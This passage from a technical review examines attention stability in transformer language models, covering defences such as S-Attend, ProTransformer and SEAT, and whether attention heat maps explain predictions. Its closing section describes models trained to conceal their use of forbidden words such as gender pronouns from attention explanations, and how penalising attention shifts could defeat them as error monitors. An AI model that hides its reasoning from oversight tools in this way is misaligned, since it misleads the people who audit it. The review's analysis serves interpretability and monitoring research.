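An older approach disturbs attention during training so that the model learns to tolerate the changes. In 2020, Kitada and Iyatomi applied adversarial training to the attention of recurrent networks, an earlier type of language model that reads text one word at a time. For transformers, Liong and colleagues found that random disturbances could have a similar effect with less computation. Their method, S-Attend, hides a random share of the attention weights in every head so the model can't depend too heavily on any one of them.

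S-Attend was tested in BERT-base on ReClor and DREAM, two of the tasks used for HackAttend. On TextFooler's edited version of ReClor, accuracy rose from 0.8% with ordinary training to 51.4% when S-Attend hid half of the attention weights. FreeLB, an earlier version of FreeLB++, scored 50.2%. On DREAM, hiding a fifth of the weights raised accuracy from 19.3% to 54.6%, slightly below FreeLB's 56.2%. Accuracy on the unedited text changed by a point or less.

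The ReClor result is suspiciously good, because the model scored only 52.8% on the clean questions. Liong and colleagues describe the test as an augmented dataset, which suggests that the attackers wrote the edits once and every model was tested on the same texts. If the attackers wrote the edits to fool the ordinary model, the edits might fail on other models simply because those models are different. Even BERT trained on extra attacked examples, without any change to its attention, scored almost as well on the edited texts (47.4%) as on clean ones (47.8%). An attacker who searched for new edits against S-Attend might find many more that work.

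HackAttend runs a new search for each model, and S-Attend offers little protection against it. When HackAttend could block 1% of the attention entries in each head it attacked, it still succeeded in 97.5% of cases on DREAM and 100% on ReClor. When it could block only 0.1%, S-Attend lowered its success rate from 91.2% to 85.1% on DREAM and from 99.6% to 87.1% on ReClor.

Liong and colleagues give only one example of attention after training, a review that praises "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis". When BERT-Attack changed "solid" to "hard", the ordinary model classified the review as negative, but the S-Attend model still classified it as positive. Liong and colleagues attribute this to the S-Attend model's ability to shift its attention to words such as "midlife" and "crisis". One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that robustness can come from attention that adapts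 to a perturbed input.

*AttentionDrop* (2025) extends random masking with two options, blurring the attention scores and adding a consistency loss. Its tests cover image classification and English-to-German translation, so they provide little evidence about robustness to typos or reworded prompts.

### Changing attention while the model runs

Other defences alter attention at inference and need no extra training. Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023) began *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* with a repair experiment much like the one Zhu and colleagues later ran on typos. They took attacked texts that a classifier got wrong and whose tokens matched the original text one to one, then replaced the attention weights in every layer with those from the original. This corrected 76% to 100% of the answers, depending on the attack and how they had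 adapted the model to the task.

But in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, restoring clean attention alone made maths answers worse. The two results may be compatible. One-to-one matching excludes words that have split into fragments, so the clean attention pattern fits the attacked text. A synonym also keeps most of the original word's meaning, whereas a letter swap can destroy it. Clean attention did help in three of Zhu and colleagues' four models once the content was clean.

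But the corrections may also overstate the role of attention. Attacks of this kind usually stop as soon as the model's answer changes, which leaves the text close to the boundary between two answers. Almost any disturbance might then restore the original answer, and Shen and colleagues describe attacked texts as unstable. Inserting attention from an unrelated text of the same length would show how often an arbitrary disturbance does so.

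Shen and colleagues' defence, dynamic attention, can't use the original text because a deployed model never receives it. In each layer, the defence adds up the attention each token receives across all heads, then masks or weakens the tokens with the highest totals. The team had found that these tokens tend to be irrelevant to the task in attacked texts. In clean texts they are mostly relevant, so the same rule could remove useful words. Weakening a fixed number of tokens made attacks take longer but didn't lower their success rate, so the final version varies the number at random between layers and between runs.

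Dynamic attention combined with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, improved robustness by up to 33% over dropout alone. Shen and colleagues also report that it withstands adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They acknowledge that researchers have broken randomised defences for images by approximating the hidden gradients, but argue that this is harder for text, where an attacker must choose whole words. An attacker could also run the same text many times and average the answers to remove much of the randomness.

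Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, change how a head combines its values. A head's output is a weighted average, which is the point z that minimises Σ_j a_j ‖v_j − z‖². Because the distances are squared, one extreme value vector can pull the average a long way. Hou and colleagues replace the squared distance with a measure that stops growing for distant values. The solution is another weighted average, which the model calculates in a few rounds:

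z_new = Σ_j a_j w_j v_j / Σ_j a_j w_j

w_j = max(1/‖v_j − z‖ − 1/γ, 0)

A token whose value is more than γ from the current output gets no weight. For example, if three tokens have weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and values (1, 0, 1), and an edit changes the third value to −10, the output of ordinary attention falls by 1.1, from 0.8 to −0.3. With γ = 4 and three rounds of reweighting, the output falls by only 0.12, from 1.00 to 0.88.

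The output is steadier in this example because the effective attention shifted, with the third token's share falling from 12% before the edit to zero after it. A penalty that kept the effective weights fixed would have prevented that shift. The reweighting also changed the clean output from 0.8 to 1.00, so it can alter a model's behaviour on ordinary text.

Hou and colleagues report that this method improved performance under TextFooler by 11.4% in RoBERTa, 19.5% in BERT and 28.3% in ALBERT, a compact version of BERT. It also improved LLaMA by 17.8% against attacks on the wording of the prompt, and Vicuna, a chat model, by 10.4% against jailbreaks. With three rounds of reweighting, the whole attention calculation takes 3.5 times as much computation.

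ProTransformer resembles the damping that Zhu and colleagues tried on typos, which also reduced attention to unusual tokens but lowered accuracy. ProTransformer, however, rescales the weights to sum to one and measures each value's distance from the head's output, so it takes less attention away from tokens that agree with the rest. The type of edit may also matter, because a model can often ignore one replaced word in a film review but may need every fragment of a misspelt word in a maths problem.

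### Would spreading attention out help?

Another option is to penalise attention rows that concentrate on a few tokens. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to try this. The paper studies attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to an output. It proves that when attention serves as the attribution, the lowest entropy a layer can reach limits how stable the scores are under attack, so a layer that can concentrate its attention more can also change it more.

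An attention row of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has a normalised entropy of 0.10. If it switches to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), 97% of the attention moves. Rows that have to stay close to an even spread can't move nearly as far, because they all resemble each other. As found earlier, a saturated row barely responds to small score changes, but it changes almost completely once the scores change enough to select a different token.

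Steadier attention scores don't guarantee more correct answers, because a head that spreads its attention evenly can be steady but can't pick out relevant words. Penalising the change in normalised entropy, which Chan and colleagues measure, would still let attention concentrate on a few words in clean inputs, but it would miss shifts that leave the entropy unchanged. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that directly tests whether an entropy penalty makes language models more robust.

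The table lists one main result for each method and whether any comparison shows that the gain comes from the attention part. The results come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Method | What it restrains | Reported gain | Does a test credit the attention part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Sensitivity of attention outputs, including the values | 10.3% → 85.3% correct on IMDB under TextFooler | No test separates attention weights from values |
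| S²R² | Size of the query and key updates | Risk from 58% below SMART's to 12% above it, after correcting Mistral | No; norm-only and segment-only versions are future work |
| S-Attend | Reliance on single attention weights | 19.3% → 54.6% correct on DREAM texts edited by TextFooler | Masking is the only addition, but attention afterwards appears for one example |
| Dynamic attention | Attention to the most-attended tokens | Up to 33% over dropout, when combined with it | The comparison credits the masking, not steadier attention |
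| ProTransformer | Pull of outlying values | 11.4% to 28.3% under TextFooler | Reweighting is the only change, and it works by moving effective attention |
| Entropy penalty | Concentration of attention | None found | Untested |

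## Do stable attention patterns explain a model's behaviour better?

Even if steadier attention doesn't make a model more accurate, it might make the model easier to understand. Researchers often use a heat map to highlight the words that received the most attention, and present it as an explanation of the model's answer. If swapping in a synonym rearranges the heat map, that explanation is hard to trust. But a heat map can stay the same under all such edits and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

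### Stable and faithful explanations

An explanation is stable if it is similar for similar inputs, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. Suppose a head that classifies film reviews spreads its attention evenly over the three words of "film was horrible". If the words have values 0, 0 and −3, the output is −1, a negative verdict. Replacing "horrible" with "wonderful", which has the value 3, changes the output to 1. The attention weights are a third each in both cases, so the JSD between them is zero. The explanation is perfectly stable, but it is the same for opposite verdicts and doesn't show that both depended on the last word.

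Stable attention is desirable only where the model's behaviour is stable, because a faithful explanation should change when the computation does. If replacing "horrible" with "terrible" changes a model's prediction from negative to positive, the model has a fault, and an unchanged attention heat map would make that fault harder to find.

### Is attention an explanation at all?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed that if attention is a faithful explanation, it should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different attention should lead to a different prediction. They tested both properties mainly on BiLSTMs (recurrent networks that read text in both directions) with one attention layer on top.

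They compared attention with gradients and with the change in the output when they removed each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the removal scores. On a task separating hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. Gradients and removal scores agreed with each other more closely than attention agreed with either of them.

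In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suggest that the recurrent network lowers the correlation because its vector at each position can contain information from the whole text. High attention on a position then doesn't mean the word there was important.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention changes the prediction by keeping a trained model's vectors fixed and replacing its attention weights. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the prediction by a median of just 0.006. Another test searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), while moving the classifier's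 output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, this search found weights close to the maximum JSD of 0.69. A diabetes task was an exception, because a few words in the medical notes strongly indicated a positive diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these results don't rule out attention as an explanation. They call the two arguments "consistency" (agreement with other importance measures) and "exclusivity" (no other attention pattern gives the same prediction). Exclusivity is a demanding requirement because a review may contain several words that each justify a negative verdict, so two different heat maps could both be reasonable. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, and also acknowledge that the trained model might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights they found.

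Wiegreffe and Pinter ran tests that address that second concern. They trained an adversarial model to produce attention as different as possible from the original model's, so the alternative weights came from a working model rather than being inserted by hand. They also trained models from different random starting points and found that attention varied between them. This variation provides a baseline, since an adversarial pattern is less remarkable if ordinary retraining changes attention almost as much.

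Transformers make attention harder to interpret in some ways. They repeatedly mix information between positions, so a late layer's attention to a position is weak evidence of which original word mattered. Brunner and colleagues also showed that, for long inputs, there are always other attention weights that give the same output, and Zhu and colleagues found that clean attention was useful only when the content was clean too. Attention may still be part of a good explanation, but it needs to be combined with the values and tested by intervention.

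### Training attention to resist disturbances

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, trained recurrent models to cope with disturbed attention. At each step, they calculated how the loss would change with each attention score, then changed the scores by a small amount in the most harmful direction:

r = ε · g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention scores, and ε sets the size of the disturbance. The model then had to predict the right answer with the disturbed scores. A second version built the disturbance from differences between the scores of words in the same text. It gave the best predictions on nine of ten tasks, and its attention correlated more strongly with gradients on all ten.

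This improves one of the two properties that Jain and Wallace looked for, but it doesn't show that steadier attention was responsible. The disturbance acts on the attention scores, so the training teaches a model to predict well despite a shift in attention, not to avoid the shift when its input changes. A later comparison in *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a model can learn the first without the second. Adding slight noise to a word's vector in a simple recurrent network moved attention more with both of Kitada and Iyatomi's methods than with ordinary training, on all four datasets. That comparison used different datasets and a reimplementation, so it is only suggestive.

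### SEAT's three requirements

Hu and colleagues try to find a replacement for ordinary attention that is more stable but still explains the model. They call it SEAT, for Stable and Explainable Attention. If w is the original attention, w̃ the replacement, and y(w) the prediction made with attention w, they require three things for every input:

- **Similar predictions.** The distance between y(w̃) and y(w) is at most γ.
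- **Similar top words.** At least a share β of the k words with the most attention are the same under w̃ and w.
- **Stability.** Adding any disturbance δ of size up to R to w̃ changes the prediction by at most α.

Surprisingly, the stability requirement is that the prediction stays the same when the attention changes, with no mention of changes to the input. Jain and Wallace treat this same behaviour as evidence against attention as an explanation. Hu and colleagues describe an unlimited R with α = 0 as the ideal, but then no change to the attention could alter the prediction, so attention would have no influence to explain. The requirement is more reasonable in practice, where R is limited, because an explanation shouldn't depend on tiny differences in weight.

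Requiring similar top words also assumes that the original attention was a good explanation. If the original attention highlighted the wrong words, SEAT would learn to highlight them too, and would do so more consistently when the input is perturbed.

### How SEAT is trained

Hu and colleagues turn the requirements into a single loss, averaged over the training texts:

L = D(y(w̃), y(w)) + λ₂ L_topk(w, w̃) + λ₁ max D(y(w̃), y(w̃ + δ))

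The maximum is over all disturbances δ no larger than R, and D is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the difference between predictions. Training for this min-max problem alternates between two steps. The first searches for the most damaging δ by repeatedly moving it in the direction that changes the prediction most, pulling it back whenever its size exceeds R. The second updates w̃ to reduce the whole loss, including the damage from that δ.

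The overlap in top words can't be used directly in the loss. It stays constant as the weights change slightly, then jumps when one word overtakes another, so its gradient gives training nothing to follow. Hu and colleagues therefore use a surrogate:

L_topk = (1/2k) (Σ over top k of w |w_i − w̃_i| + Σ over top k of w̃ |w_i − w̃_i|)

For example, take k = 2 and original weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the replacement is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the two patterns share one of their top two words, and the surrogate is (0.3 + 0.6)/4, or 0.225. If the replacement is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), they share both words but the surrogate is still 0.2, so it penalises changes in the weights even when the top words stay the same. In the experiments, k was 7 and the overlap reached 93% on two of the four datasets. One of these was SST, a collection of film-review sentences that average 19 words, so two random sets of seven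 would overlap by about 37%.

### Did attention become more stable?

The experiments covered four binary classification datasets and three encoders: a simple recurrent network, a BiLSTM and BERT. For each encoder, they tested the attention in a single extra layer that combines the encoder's outputs into one vector, so the BERT results don't show whether the 144 attention heads inside BERT became more stable.

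**Random seeds.** Hu and colleagues trained the simple recurrent network from different random starting points and measured the JSD between the attention patterns. With SEAT, the patterns were more alike on three of the four datasets. This makes heat maps more reproducible, but not necessarily more faithful. Two such models may reach the same answer in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ.

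When slight random noise was added to one word's vector in BERT on SST, the JSD was 0.005 with ordinary attention and about 0.0000003 with SEAT. If attention were spread evenly over 19 words, these values would correspond to moving about 3% and about 0.02% of it from one word to another. F1, a measure of accuracy, barely differed (0.912 and 0.907).

In the BERT experiments, Hu and colleagues replaced one word with its closest synonym. The JSD on SST was 0.315 with ordinary attention and 0.0000016 with SEAT. However, on all four datasets, the values for SEAT and five of its six rivals exactly match the paper's values for a stronger version of the noise test. Only the values for ordinary attention differ. Hu and colleagues probably copied results from one table to the other, so this comparison is not reliable evidence about synonyms. They also report that SEAT did best when they replaced two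 or three words.

Other figures are inconsistent too. SEAT's JSD for the BiLSTM on SST is about 0.0000002 in one appendix table, but 0.028 in another, for tests of the separate loss terms at the same noise level. The measure of change in the predictions should lie between 0 and 1 by the paper's formula, but it exceeds 20 for some models. SEAT probably steadies the attention, but these inconsistencies make it hard to know by how much.

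### Did the explanations become more faithful?

Hu and colleagues use three measures to argue that SEAT is more faithful. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when they delete the top words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when they keep only those words, so lower is better. Sensitivity is the smallest change to the top words' vectors that flips the prediction, and they treat lower as better. The table shows how each part of the loss affected BERT on SST.

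| Added to the loss | Attention JSD under noise | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary attention) | 0.140 | 0.003 | 0.310 | 0.009 |
| Stability term | 0.114 | 0.002 | 0.280 | 0.005 |
| Top-word term | 0.006 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Both | 0.0000002 | 0.497 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

The full method did best on every measure, but the stability term alone slightly lowered comprehensiveness. It also lowered it slightly in the simple recurrent network (from 5.74 to 5.28) and more than halved it in the BiLSTM (from 5.18 to 2.22). These values exceed 1, so they can't be differences in probability and presumably use another scale. The stability term alone did improve sufficiency and sensitivity. In BERT, though, most of the gain in comprehensiveness and sufficiency appeared only after adding the top-word term, which ties SEAT to the original attention.

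The rise in comprehensiveness from 0.003 to 0.497 is puzzling. If SEAT and the original attention agree on most of the top words, deleting each method's top words removes nearly the same text. Much of the rise must then come from how the model responds to the shortened text, rather than from a better choice of words to highlight.

These measures can show whether the highlighted words matter to the prediction, which is part of faithfulness. A heat map that fails them is a poor guide to the model. But deleting words also produces odd text, which may itself lower the model's confidence. The measures don't show whether the words affected the answer through attention, how they combined, or whether the sizes of the weights mean anything. Someone could score well on them without looking at attention, by deleting words one at a time and highlighting those with the largest effects.

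Sensitivity is especially hard to compare between models. SEAT's lower score means that a smaller change to the words its explanation ranks as most important flips the answer. By this measure the model has become more fragile, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its predictions are more stable.

### Consistency across layers

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "consistency" in another sense. Its Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS) estimates how important each input token is in decoder models, which generate text. Tokens that receive the strongest attention more consistently across layers should score higher.

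Lan and colleagues report that MACS is about as faithful as more complex techniques, while using 22% less graphics memory and taking 30% less time. These results don't show that attention explains a model better when it stays stable across inputs, because MACS uses only one run of the model with one prompt. Every layer might attend most to "explains" in the clean ice question and to a fragment of "expkains" in the misspelt one. Attention would then be consistent across layers for both questions, even though the explanation had changed.

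Attention sinks can also be consistent across layers, so any score of this kind needs some way to discount them.

### A more modest use

Li and colleagues treat shifts between segments of text only as a diagnostic proxy, because the output also depends on the value vectors, the rest of the decoder and the training objective. For example, a shift away from the sentence that contains a patient's diagnosis would be a reason to check whether the summary still reports the diagnosis correctly, but it wouldn't show that the shift caused a mistake.

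A proxy can be useful without being faithful, but it must correlate with the failures it is supposed to reveal. As discussed earlier, there is little evidence of such a correlation among equally damaged prompts. Any correlation could also weaken once developers train a model to keep its attention stable.

### What happens when training penalises the signal?

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, show how a model can learn to look as if it ignores words that it still uses. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

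R = −λ ln(1 − attention on forbidden words)

With λ = 1, the penalty is 1.20 when those words receive 70% of the attention and 0.01 when they receive 1%. The ordinary loss still rewards correct answers, so the model can lower its total loss by using the forbidden words while giving them little attention.

In one task, the models had to identify a person's gender from a biography, with pronouns as the forbidden words. In another, they judged the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review was forbidden. The table gives results with λ = 1.

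| Model and task | Attention on forbidden words | Accuracy | Accuracy without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 80.8% → under 0.001% | 100% → 99.9% | 72.8% |
| BERT, sentiment | 59.0% → under 0.001% | 90.8% → 90.6% | 50.4% |
| BiLSTM, sentiment | 77.7% → 0.07% | 76.9% → 61.0% | 49.1% |
| Separate word vectors, sentiment | 48.4% → 8.7% | 70.7% → 48.4% | 48.9% |

BERT kept its accuracy while its attention to the forbidden words almost vanished. The last column shows that it couldn't have reached that accuracy without using those words. On sentiment, the weaker models lost accuracy and the simplest one fell to chance, so a model can't always keep its accuracy when its attention to these words is reduced.

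Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the simpler models got around the penalty. The BiLSTM passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. It still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time when the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero. The model with separate word vectors couldn't pass information between positions, so it learned longer vectors for the pronouns. A word with 1% of the attention can contribute as much as one with 50% if its vector is 50 times longer.

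The heat maps misled people who relied on them. Three graduate students read biographies that a BiLSTM had classified as a physician's or a surgeon's, with the most attended words highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the model used ordinary attention, but none when it was penalised. They rated the penalised model's heat maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). Heat maps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method scored only 1.00, because they usually highlighted a single uninformative word.

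The study was small, and the right answer for each prediction is uncertain. The models were about 96% accurate with gender words and 93% to 94% without them, so they could have made most predictions without using gender. But the penalised model kept the extra accuracy that gender words provided, so it must have used them some of the time.

An attention-consistency penalty could have a similar side effect. Suppose large attention shifts initially accompany wrong answers, so they can be used to flag likely errors. If training then penalises the shifts, the model can reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive to misleading changes, as the developer intends. But it can also keep its attention weights fixed while the perturbation still affects the answer through the values, the MLPs or tokens that the penalty doesn't cover. Shifts would then be tiny for both right and wrong answers, so their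 size would no longer help identify errors, even if just as many answers were wrong.

The effect is likely to be weaker than in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, because their task loss rewarded the models for using the forbidden words, whereas nothing rewards a model for being misled by a typo. AttCT, which penalises attention shifts and by default has no task loss, also greatly reduced the influence of misleading hints on the answers. The risk should be larger when another part of the training rewards the behaviour that the penalty discourages, such as agreeing with users.

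It is unclear if anyone has tested whether attention shifts still warn of errors after training has penalised them. The AttCT experiments measured how the trained models behaved, but not whether attention shifts predicted their errors. Until someone tests this, a developer who penalises attention shifts shouldn't treat small shifts as evidence that the model is working properly, and should monitor it with a signal that the training didn't target.
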